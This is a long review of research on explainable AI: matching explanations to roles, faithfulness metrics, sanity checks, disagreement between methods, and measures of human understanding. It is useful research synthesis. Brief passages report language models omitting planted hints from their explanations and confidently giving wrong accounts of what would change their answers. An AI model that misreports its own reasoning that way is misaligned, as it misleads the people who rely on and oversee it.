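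A single long document for everyone would give each reader irrelevant facts, which weakened people's judgements in Tetlock and Boettger's experiments. The stronger objection to it is that some people shouldn't see what others need. Similar past cases would help the caseworker but reveal other people's private affairs to the claimant. The exact weights would help the developer, but also anyone planning to cheat. Tomsett and colleagues therefore suggest giving each role its own level of access. The agency could abuse this arrangement by citing fraud as a reason to tell claimants nothing. Giving the claimant the facts without the weights is a fair compromise, because she can correct an error while a cheat learns less.

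### Matching explanations to roles under the EU AI Act

*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, an October 2025 workshop paper by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, tries to turn such differences into a procedure. It matches the high-risk uses and the roles connected with the EU's AI Act to six properties that an explanation should have. An explanation should be faithful to the model, robust to small changes in the input, intuitive to lay people, verifiable against expert knowledge, actionable (so that someone can use it to change the model or its output), and scalable to large models.

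Faithfulness is required for everybody. The other properties depend on the person's main purpose:

| Role | Main purpose | Properties to put first |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, who develops the model | Improve it | Actionability, scalability |
| Deployer, who puts it to use | Check it against expertise | Robustness, verifiability |
| Auditor | Check compliance | Verifiability, scalability |
| Subject of the decision | Learn how to change the decision | Intuitiveness, actionability |

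The designer then adds properties according to what the system does. Explanations should be verifiable and actionable if the system decides access to welfare, and intuitive if it carries out surveillance. A fraud tool arguably does both, so the designer has to judge which function matters more or end up with nearly every property on the list.

The framework is a useful checklist for narrowing down methods, but it is coarse. It places both the caseworker and the manager on the deployer's side, although the caseworker needs to understand a claim and the manager needs to understand a threshold. It defines the subject's purpose as changing the decision, which fits a student who can study harder better than a claimant who has done nothing wrong. Krutský and colleagues considered including a process for objections, but left it out because it belongs to the system as a whole, not the explanation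 method. They illustrate the framework with software that monitors students for cheating, and report no test with users.

### What organisations used explanations for

In practice, explanations long served the people who needed them least urgently. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations of single outputs.

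Mostly, engineers used explanations to debug models before release. Engineers were the audience in five of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list, and the rest served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served applicants or patients. Wachter and colleagues had hoped that counterfactual explanations would help people challenge decisions, but the only one of the eight deployments that used them was for engineers. It concerned access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme.

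Organisations had reasons to keep explanations internal. Attributions often disagreed with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidence in the data. An engineer can treat such a disagreement as a clue to a fault, but a customer would see only a strange reason. Some explanations also took too long to compute or risked exposing private data. Many organisations had no clear idea why they wanted explanations, and some interviewees said explainability had become a formality for executives.

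These interviews took place before language models made it easy to show every user a paragraph of reasons, so the proportions may have changed a great deal. The sample also leaned towards members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, and these organisations were probably more interested in explanations than most.

People's needs also shift during a project. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) identified three roles in industry, which they call model builders, breakers and consumers. Breakers include the experts and auditors who look for faults. People in different roles had different ideas of what counted as interpretable, and they negotiated these as the work went on. An agency that asks its caseworkers what they need explained only once, before the tool is built, may therefore get answers that soon go out of date.

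### Do people want explanations at all?

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, set out to write a "Playbook" for developers that lists what people in each role want from explanations. They interviewed 18 professionals, 16 of them men, who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. All were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees. The interviews followed seven prepared questions and lasted 23 minutes on average. They covered how someone had explained a system to the participant and when more knowledge would have helped. The researchers looked for themes in the transcripts.

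The researchers expected all participants to want explanations, and better ones than they had. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. The rest were indifferent or not interested. This is striking because the wording encouraged participants to say yes. One question asked whether they wanted to know more about AI systems to use them better, and the consent form had already described such systems as black boxes.

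The figure is very uncertain. Even in a random sample, nine out of 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters, but the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. The figure also depends on how the researchers interpreted the answers, since only three participants said outright that they wanted explanations of how the AI works. And because the participants were highly educated professionals, we can't infer from their answers what a benefit claimant wants.

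Eleven participants said that they or others sometimes need to seek out technical details themselves. Participants liked to change inputs and watch what happened, and they wanted to talk to the engineers. Many cared more about the data than about how the model worked. They asked what data the model had learned from, whether that data was biased, and whether it resembled the case at hand. They also wanted to see where a system fails. Some needed to explain the output to somebody else, like the analyst who might otherwise have to tell a commander that he didn't know how the system reached its answer. A caseworker using the fraud tool might get more help from a practice version and a developer's phone number than from a better chart.

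The interviews are also evidence against designing one fixed explanation for each role, because nearly all the participants had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing. Hoffman and colleagues mention an IBM demonstration with separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. Separate screens are a sensible starting point, provided a loan officer who knows statistics can open the data scientist's screen.

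### Stated needs and measured benefits

Asking people what they want is a good way to learn their goals, but it doesn't reliably show what will help them. Researchers often don't ask the people concerned. Liao and colleagues asked designers about users, and acknowledge that the results reflect only the designers' views. In the Playbook interviews, participants talked about other people's need for explanations more often than their own.

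The designers' low ranking of performance shows how this can mislead. They doubted that lay users could interpret accuracy figures, and some worried that a gap between a model's accuracy in tests and in use would put people off. That worry is as much about the product's success as about the user's needs. A manager needs error rates to choose a sensible threshold for fraud investigations, even if nobody thinks to ask for them.

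People also rarely ask for kinds of explanation they have never seen. The designers reported only three "what if" or "how to be that" questions from users, and ranked these categories low. But when the designers considered the categories during the interviews, they thought of several uses for them, such as letting a supply-chain manager compare the costs of different plans.

The finding that people ask "why" after a surprise raises the most serious difficulty. A caseworker who expects the woman with three addresses to be a fraudster won't be surprised by a score of 82, so she has no reason to ask for an explanation, even though she is about to make a mistake. If the agency shows explanations only on request, she will see them mainly when she already disagrees with the tool. An explanation she didn't request might help her more, or she might ignore it.

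To find out which of these would happen, the agency would have to give some caseworkers the explanation and others only the score, then compare how many innocent claimants each group investigates and how many frauds it misses. Interviews can't show this, because they don't measure decisions. The agency would also need to investigate a random sample of the claims that caseworkers let through, because otherwise it would never learn about most of the missed frauds.

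## How can an explanation be tested without human subjects?

An experiment with caseworkers takes time, and an agency may not want to try out an explanation on real claims before anyone has checked it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of explanations into three levels according to who takes part:

- Application-grounded: real users carry out the real task, or part of it. For example, caseworkers decide which claims to investigate, some with the explanation and some without.
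- Human-grounded: people carry out a simpler task that keeps the essentials. For example, volunteers read a claim and its explanation and guess the score.
- Functionally-grounded: nobody takes part. A researcher computes a quantity that stands in for quality, such as the number of inputs in the explanation.

Functionally-grounded tests are inexpensive, but many of them assume something about what people understand. For example, shortening a list of rules improves it only if people understand shorter lists better. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think these tests are most appropriate for kinds of explanation that experiments with people have already validated. They also accept such tests when a method is too immature to try on people, or when an experiment would be unethical.

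Researchers often don't test their explanation methods. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only examples that looked convincing, and one in five reported a test with users.

Examples of explanations are weak evidence because nobody can tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to the model. If a heatmap highlights the corner of an X-ray, the model may rely on the corner, or the model may be sound and the heatmap wrong. Some researchers cited by Nauta and colleagues also argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over more faithful ones. Faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the model, so testing it without people is more than a cheap substitute for a user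 study.

### Twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues drew up a list of twelve properties that a good explanation should have, which they call Co-12.

| Group | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model |
| | Completeness | It covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible |
| | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
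| | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | It shows why this output occurred and not another |
| | Covariate complexity | It uses concepts people understand, combined in simple ways |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| | Composition | Its format and wording are clear |
| | Confidence | It states how certain the output or the explanation is |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
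| | Coherence | It fits what people already know and believe |
| | Controllability | The user can interact with it or change it |

The list separates correctness (faithfulness) from coherence (plausibility). It doesn't rank the properties, although some conflict. For example, an explanation that covers everything a large model does can't also be short. Researchers therefore choose properties from the list. *EXCODER* (2026), on time series classification, tests completeness by deleting or preserving parts of the input, and continuity by changing the input slightly.

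### The main metrics

In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's output for an input x, and e(x) is a feature attribution with one number eⱼ for each feature j.

Surrogate agreement applies to explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's weighted sum. A researcher runs the model f and the surrogate g on n inputs z₁ … zₙ and counts how often they match:

agreement = (number of zᵢ with g(zᵢ) = f(zᵢ)) / n

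If the outputs are scores, the researcher averages the squared differences instead. A surrogate can match the model's outputs while using different inputs. If every patient in the test has both a fever and a fast pulse, or neither, a surrogate that uses only fever may agree perfectly with a model that uses only pulse.

A deletion curve tests whether the features that an attribution ranks highest affect the model's output. The researcher deletes the features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the output after each deletion. A faithful attribution should make the output fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts with all features deleted and restores them in the same order, so a large area is good.

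DeYoung and colleagues proposed a related pair of measures for text models. If S is the set of features that the explanation selects, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(S alone)

If an explanation identifies the features the model relies on, removing those features should lower the output substantially (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those features should leave it nearly unchanged (sufficiency close to zero).

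Stability is about small changes in the input. One common measure takes the worst case among the inputs x′ close to x:

instability = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The comparison is fair only where the model's output stays roughly the same, since an explanation should change when the output does. Sparsity is the number of features with eⱼ ≠ 0, so a lower number means a shorter explanation. A worthless explanation can do very well on both stability and sparsity. For example, if a screen attributed every alert to the patient's temperature, its explanations would be perfectly stable and contain only one feature.

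### A worked example

Suppose the sepsis alert uses the formula

score = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c

where a is 1 if the patient has a fever, b is 1 if she has a fast pulse, and c is 1 if her white cell count is raised. Each is 0 otherwise. A patient with a fever, a fast pulse and a normal white cell count has a = b = 1 and c = 0, so she scores 0.8. A faithful attribution ranks fever first, then pulse, then white cells. A wrong attribution has them in the reverse order. Deleting a feature means setting it to 0.

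| Measure | Faithful order (a, b, c) | Wrong order (c, b, a) |
|---|---|---|
| Score after deleting the top feature | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Area under the deletion curve | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Area under the insertion curve | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency of the top feature | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The faithful order does better on every measure. We can also use the example to check a surrogate that leaves out white cells, g = 0.5a + 0.3b. If the alert sounds at 0.5 or above, this surrogate agrees with the model on seven of the eight possible combinations of readings. It misses the patient with a fast pulse and a raised white cell count but no fever, who scores exactly 0.5 on the model but 0.3 on the surrogate.

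These results depend on the value that replaces a deleted reading. If the researcher used an average of 0.5 instead of 0, deleting white cells would raise the score to 0.9. The "wrong" attribution would also be right for a doctor who wants to know which reading could still push the score up, because the readings other than white cells are already at their maximum. A deletion test therefore assumes that the explanation is meant to show how much each reading contributed compared with a chosen starting point.

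### Deletion can create impossible inputs

In the example, deletion produces a believable patient, because plenty of people have a fast pulse without a fever. Other inputs are harder to delete. If the model took the pulse as a number, setting it to zero would describe a patient whose heart had stopped. Blacking out part of an X-ray produces an image unlike any in the training data. If the score then falls, the deletion curve does not show whether the model lost information it needed or reacted to a strange input.

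Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR) as a remedy. It deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and retrains the model without them, so inputs lacking those features are no longer unfamiliar to the model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often need explanations of models they can't access. A hospital that buys its sepsis software, for example, can't retrain it. Retraining also produces a different model. If fever and fast pulse usually occur together, a model retrained without fever can rely on pulse and lose little accuracy, even though the original relied heavily on fever. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that fever didn't matter to the original model.

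Replacing the removed values with realistic ones, such as another patient's pulse, avoids implying that the patient's heart has stopped, and doesn't require retraining the model. But the researcher still has to choose whose pulse to use, and that choice may change the result.

### Sanity checks on heatmaps

A heatmap can look convincing but have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. If a heatmap of a CT scan stays the same when the network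 is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a slight change in each pixel, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their heatmaps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model.

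Adebayo and colleagues got different results for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, depending on how they compared the heatmaps. After they randomised several of the network's layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the heatmap for a real explanation. But the signs of the attributions had changed, and a rank correlation that took signs into account fell to zero almost at once.

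Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of pictures may have caused the failures. When a picture contains a single digit on a black background, a method may highlight the digit even for a random network, and the digit is also the correct thing to highlight. So they built pictures with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network on labels that depended only on the espresso. Guided BackProp passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one.

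Their evidence is mainly a set of example heatmaps, but the objection is a good one. It weakens the case against Guided BackProp, but doesn't make the test a good way to choose a method. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a heatmap that is independent of the model, and point out that if both plain gradients and Guided BackProp pass, the test gives no reason to prefer either. The test is still in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and is worth running because it is easy and can expose a gross fault. It also catches faults that other metrics miss, since the methods that failed it had performed very well on those metrics, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

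### When methods disagree

If several methods gave the same explanation, a user might feel safe relying on it. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Most looked at whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Nearly all thought the numbers themselves weren't comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these views into measures, the simplest of which is

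feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

A stricter version counts only features that hold the same position in both lists.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP (which uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the features) ranked regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

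Disagreement doesn't always mean a method is wrong. In the sepsis example, the gradient gives white cells a weight of 0.2 because a rise in the count would raise the score. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives them 0 because a normal count has added nothing to this patient's score. Both weights are correct. Krishna and colleagues' results are consistent with this, at least for the defendants. The plain gradient agreed closely with a smoothed version of itself, and gradient-times-input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

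Users don't seem to resolve disagreements this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and academic researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This would spare users the confusion of conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model. It seems better to first establish whether the user wants to know what contributed to the score or what would change it, and then use a method that answers that question.

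Even once the question is settled, the ranking may be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. In its experiments, when two such features had equal effects, SHAP's ordering of them flipped nearly half the time. If fever and pulse were strongly correlated and had equal effects, it would be more accurate for the screen to list them together without ranking them.

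### What attributions can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods can fail at a very common use of explanations, inferring how a feature affects the output. A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the feature makes no difference, though people often read them that way.

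The theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between this output and an average or baseline output:

Σⱼ eⱼ = f(x) − average of f

An attribution method is linear if it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get by itself whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature.

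A model with one feature shows why this is a problem. Suppose a score depends only on pulse, averages 0.3 across all patients, and is 0.7 for one patient. Completeness then requires the attribution of pulse to be 0.4, the difference between the two. But the attribution is 0.4 whether the score rises, falls or stays flat as pulse increases from this patient's rate, so a doctor can't tell from it whether a faster pulse would raise the score.

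Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features and treat the doctor's problem as a statistical test. She has to decide between two claims about the model, for example that the score rises with pulse near this patient's value and that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are her chances of being right when one or the other is true. Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on each, and any other way of guessing also gives a total of 1. The theorem states that for any rule based only on a complete and linear attribution,

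specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so she can't be sure of doing better than guessing. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the patient but differ elsewhere by just enough to give the same attribution. It needs models flexible enough to do this, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Linear models such as the sepsis formula are exempt.

This is a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image results may understate how useful heatmaps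 are, because the experiment treated each pixel as a feature, while people look at regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributing the output to groups of features avoids some of these failures, though it also finds that ordinary attributions fail for very simple functions when features are correlated.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which function the model could be. If we know only that the function is smooth enough to have a gradient, neither gradients nor counterfactual explanations are informative. The result is less absolute than the title suggests, because they also derive conditions under which explanation methods become informative. The user must already know something about the model,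 such as how quickly its output can change.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model. To find out whether a faster pulse would raise the score, the doctor can enter a faster pulse. With many features, this takes a lot of computation. In their example, checking with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs, even if the model's output can't change abruptly. For a score with a few inputs, it takes almost no computation.

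### Testing prose explanations

A language model's explanation has no numbers to rank, so deletion curves don't apply directly. Researchers change the input instead and check whether the explanation mentions the change. They put a question to the model, add a phrase, and put it again. If the answer changes, the phrase probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention it:

mention rate = (cases where the explanation mentions the phrase) / (cases where the phrase changed the answer)

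Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment with planted answers, in which the models usually failed to mention the hint, was a test of this kind.

An explanation that repeats the entire question gets a mention rate of 100%, and mentioning a phrase isn't the same as giving it the right weight. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models, partly because trivial changes can alter the output. If removing a comma changes a diagnosis, no sensible explanation would mention the comma, so the test would count the explanation as unfaithful. That would be strictly correct, but the more important problem for the doctor would be that such a trivial change affects the diagnosis.

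Another approach is to have the model propose the change itself. Suppose a language model refuses a loan and states that an income of £45,000 would have changed its answer. The researcher enters that income and checks whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this test and measures how small the proposed change is. The second measure is necessary because a model could always pass by rewriting the whole application.

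*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. The measure of faithfulness is how much the explanation improves the accuracy of these predictions. The observer can be another language model, so the test doesn't require human subjects, although researchers also run it with people.

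*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) finds that explanations help both human and language-model observers predict a model's behavior. Without an explanation, observers tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong. The size of the benefit depended on the observer and on how the researchers altered the questions, so a single figure from such a test means little without those details.

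These results are more encouraging than the mention rates, but they don't contradict them, because an explanation can leave out a planted hint and still describe how the model handles ordinary questions. Prediction may be the more useful test for a doctor who wants to know when to expect mistakes. But an auditor investigating whether a model used a patient's race needs to know what the explanation left out, and good predictions on other questions won't reveal that.

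### Proposals for a standard procedure

Results from different papers are hard to compare because there are so many tests. At a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, in spring 2025, Timo Speith presented early findings from a review of 160 publications, which had proposed nearly 250 properties to evaluate. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report what the seminar's 20 participants suggested instead.

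The participants define a short list of criteria and state for each whether the evidence comes from the model or from people, and whether it is objective or self-reported. Evidence for fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and stability comes from the model, though people may have to judge which inputs count as similar. Evidence for understanding, trust, reliance and the joint performance of person and system comes from people. They recommend checking fidelity and stability first, so that nobody runs a user study on an explanation that misdescribes the model.

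They also match the criteria to the use. For an audit, they prioritise fidelity, stability, the auditor's actual understanding, and coverage (how many cases the explanations deal with), and consider reliance and joint performance irrelevant. For decision support, they plan an experiment in which nurses choose which patient gets an intensive-care bed, and judge the explanations mainly by the nurses' choices.

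The order of testing is sensible, but the proposals are far from a standard. The definitions of fidelity and stability are deliberately general, with no formula or pass mark, so two teams could follow them and get results that can't be compared. Nobody had yet run the proposed experiments. The participants also recommend that auditors report trusting the system, which is odd because a good explanation of a discriminatory system should make them distrust it.

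### Faithful explanations that don't help

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be useless to the person making the decision. A printout of every weight in a neural network is completely faithful, but no doctor could use it. The sepsis formula is easy to read, but it may not help the doctor much either. The attribution of 0.5 to fever and 0.3 to pulse is exactly right, but she could already see both on the chart.

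A doctor who sees a sepsis alert has to decide whether it is a false alarm. Suppose two patients have the same readings, but one has sepsis and the other has a mild infection and has just climbed the stairs. The model gives both the same score, and a faithful explanation of that score is also the same. To tell the patients apart, the doctor has to use information the model doesn't have. Comparing the explanation with the model can't measure whether it prompts her to do this, because that depends on what she knows and notices.

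## How is a person's understanding of a system measured?

A researcher can measure how well a doctor understands a sepsis alert by asking her whether she understands it, having her describe how it works, or setting her a task that requires her to understand it. Tasks give the strongest evidence because they don't depend on how well she judges or describes her own understanding.

### Questionnaires

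In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly) after working with the system. One statement is that the explanation has enough detail, and another is that it lets the user judge when to trust the system.

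They separate satisfaction with an explanation from its goodness. Independent judges, who must not have built the system, assess goodness with a yes-or-no checklist. They consider the explanation by itself, not in use. The checklist and the satisfaction scale have nearly the same content, but their results can differ. For example, judges might approve a clear and detailed account of how the sepsis score works, while a doctor who wants to recognise false alarms finds it useless.

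The evidence that the scale works is limited. Thirty-five practitioners judged most of the draft statements relevant, and people's answers to different statements were consistent with each other. Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong, so this was an easy test, and it doesn't show that the scale can distinguish a true explanation from a convincing false one.

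Hoffman and colleagues also compiled a trust scale from older ones, with statements such as "I am wary of the [tool]". They recommend using it repeatedly during a study, since one surprising error can change a user's trust. They infer that the scale is reliable from its overlap with scales that others had tested. One statement is that the user can count on the tool to be correct all the time, which nobody should agree with if the tool makes mistakes.

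Workload scales measure how much effort a task takes. The best known, the NASA Task Load Index, covers mental effort, time pressure and frustration, among other things. Some researchers instead ask a single question about mental demand. Workload matters because a doctor may skip an explanation that takes too much effort. But a low rating could mean either that she understood the explanation easily or that she hardly looked at it.

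Answers also depend on when the researcher asks. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), 80 students played patients over six simulated weeks. A diagnostic program diagnosed them with irritable bowel syndrome, then changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease when they failed to recover. One group first read a general account of the program's method, including a warning that its first diagnosis could be wrong. These students were no more satisfied from week to week than students who got no explanation, but at the end they agreed more strongly that they understood why the diagnosis had changed, a benefit that the weekly satisfaction ratings did not show. Another group saw reasons for each diagnosis, which raised satisfaction mainly around the time of the change.

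### Why satisfaction misleads

People often think they understand complex systems better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A doctor may think she knows how the sepsis alert works until someone asks her why it sounded for a patient without a fever. Hoffman and colleagues note that asking people to explain how a system works can correct the illusion. A researcher could therefore ask the doctor to rate her understanding before and after she explains the alert step by step. If her rating falls, the first one was probably too high.

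An explanation may not need any content to win trust. Eiband and colleagues found little difference in trust between real explanations and placebic ones, which look like explanations but give no information. Their study, one of the user studies from 2015 to 2019 reviewed in *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020), had only 30 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference.

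False explanations can do more harm than empty ones. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani on a biased model. Participants trusted the model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it. A researcher who chose explanations by their trust scores would have picked the misleading ones.

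Fluent prose from a language model may have a similar effect, because it looks detailed and complete, which the satisfaction scale rewards. *Would this change your answer?* provides some indirect evidence. It trained two language models to explain their own behaviour and had other language models predict that behaviour from the explanations. The trained models confidently described specific changes that would alter their answers, and were often wrong. Their explanations helped weaker observer models but misled stronger ones. The observers were not people, so the paper can't settle how a doctor would react, but she would have no obvious way of telling the wrong explanations from the right ones.

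### Mental models

A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works. Researchers elicit it by having people think aloud during a task, explain the system in their own words, draw a diagram of it, or look for faults in someone else's explanation. Hoffman and colleagues describe a quick version in which the user reads an explanation, lists what is right and wrong with it, and compares her list with an expert's.

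To score the results, a researcher can break the user's account into separate claims and compare them with an expert's. Suppose the expert makes four claims about the sepsis alert:

- It uses temperature, pulse and white cell count.
- Fever counts most.
- The alert sounds at a score of 0.5.
- The software doesn't know why a pulse is fast.

A doctor who gives the first three of the expert's four claims scores 75%, but she lacks the fourth, which would help her most with false alarms. The score also doesn't reflect any false beliefs she adds, such as that the alert depends on the patient's age. Someone has to decide which claims matter for her purpose.

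Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring understanding with more than one method because the results may not agree. In a study by St-Cyr and Burns, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour. Berry and Broadbent found that people could control a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly or even wrongly. A person's account of a system is therefore most useful as a measure when she has to explain the system to others, as an auditor does. For a doctor who receives an alert, what she can do with it is more important.

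### Predicting the system's output

Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output with the help of an explanation. In a forward test, the doctor sees a new patient's readings and predicts whether the alert will sound. In a counterfactual test, she sees a patient whose alert did sound, with the explanation, and predicts whether it would still sound if one reading were different. For example, if the patient had a fever and a fast pulse, she might have to predict whether the alert would still sound without the fever. Researchers measure how much the explanation improves the accuracy of these predictions, as they do with language models' explanations.

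A badly designed test can exaggerate this gain. LIME's explanations include a predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation for the case they have to predict can read off the answer. In the forward test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) explained some cases and tested people on others. They also balanced cases the model got right against cases it got wrong, so that nobody could do well just by knowing the true answer. Participants had to answer every question, because otherwise explanations that apply to only a few cases would have looked better than they were.

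Hase and Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's outputs. Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics gave over 2,100 answers about two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that estimated whether people earned more than $50,000. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from about 71%, but on the reviews by only 1 point, from about 63%. Explanations that compared a case with a typical example raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by almost 10 points. Only this gain and LIME's gain on the income data were statistically significant. Students gave a combination of four methods some of their highest ratings, but it didn't clearly help them, and ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped with counterfactual tests.

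Even the two positive results are uncertain. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to reach significance by chance even if none of the explanations worked. Only a handful of students saw each method with each dataset, so the experiment could have missed gains of several points. The experiment is better evidence that ratings are a poor guide than that LIME works for tabular data.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which found that language models' explanations help people predict the models' answers, used a counterfactual test of this kind. Participants read explanations by GPT-4, which were either chains of thought or justifications it wrote after answering. The researchers told participants to predict the "robot's" answer rather than give the one they believed was correct, because otherwise the test would have measured their knowledge of the subject.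 GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the benefit may not hold for current models.

Most advice also differs from short answers to questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer outputs. Explanations helped observers predict a model's news summaries but left much room for improvement in predicting its medical suggestions. The researchers think the test may suit tasks that require a skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge. Perhaps an explanation of how a model summarises one article also applies to the next, while its reason for recommending one drug gives observers little help in predicting what it will say about others.

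### Catching the system's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output are more likely to notice when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model.

Every participant saw the same eight facts about each flat. One group had no model. The others all saw the same prediction for each flat, but their model used either two of the facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, and they saw either its formula or just its output. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each flat, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

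People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions, even though people would have done better on ordinary flats by accepting those predictions.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the formula was a faithful explanation and showed exactly why the prediction was wrong.

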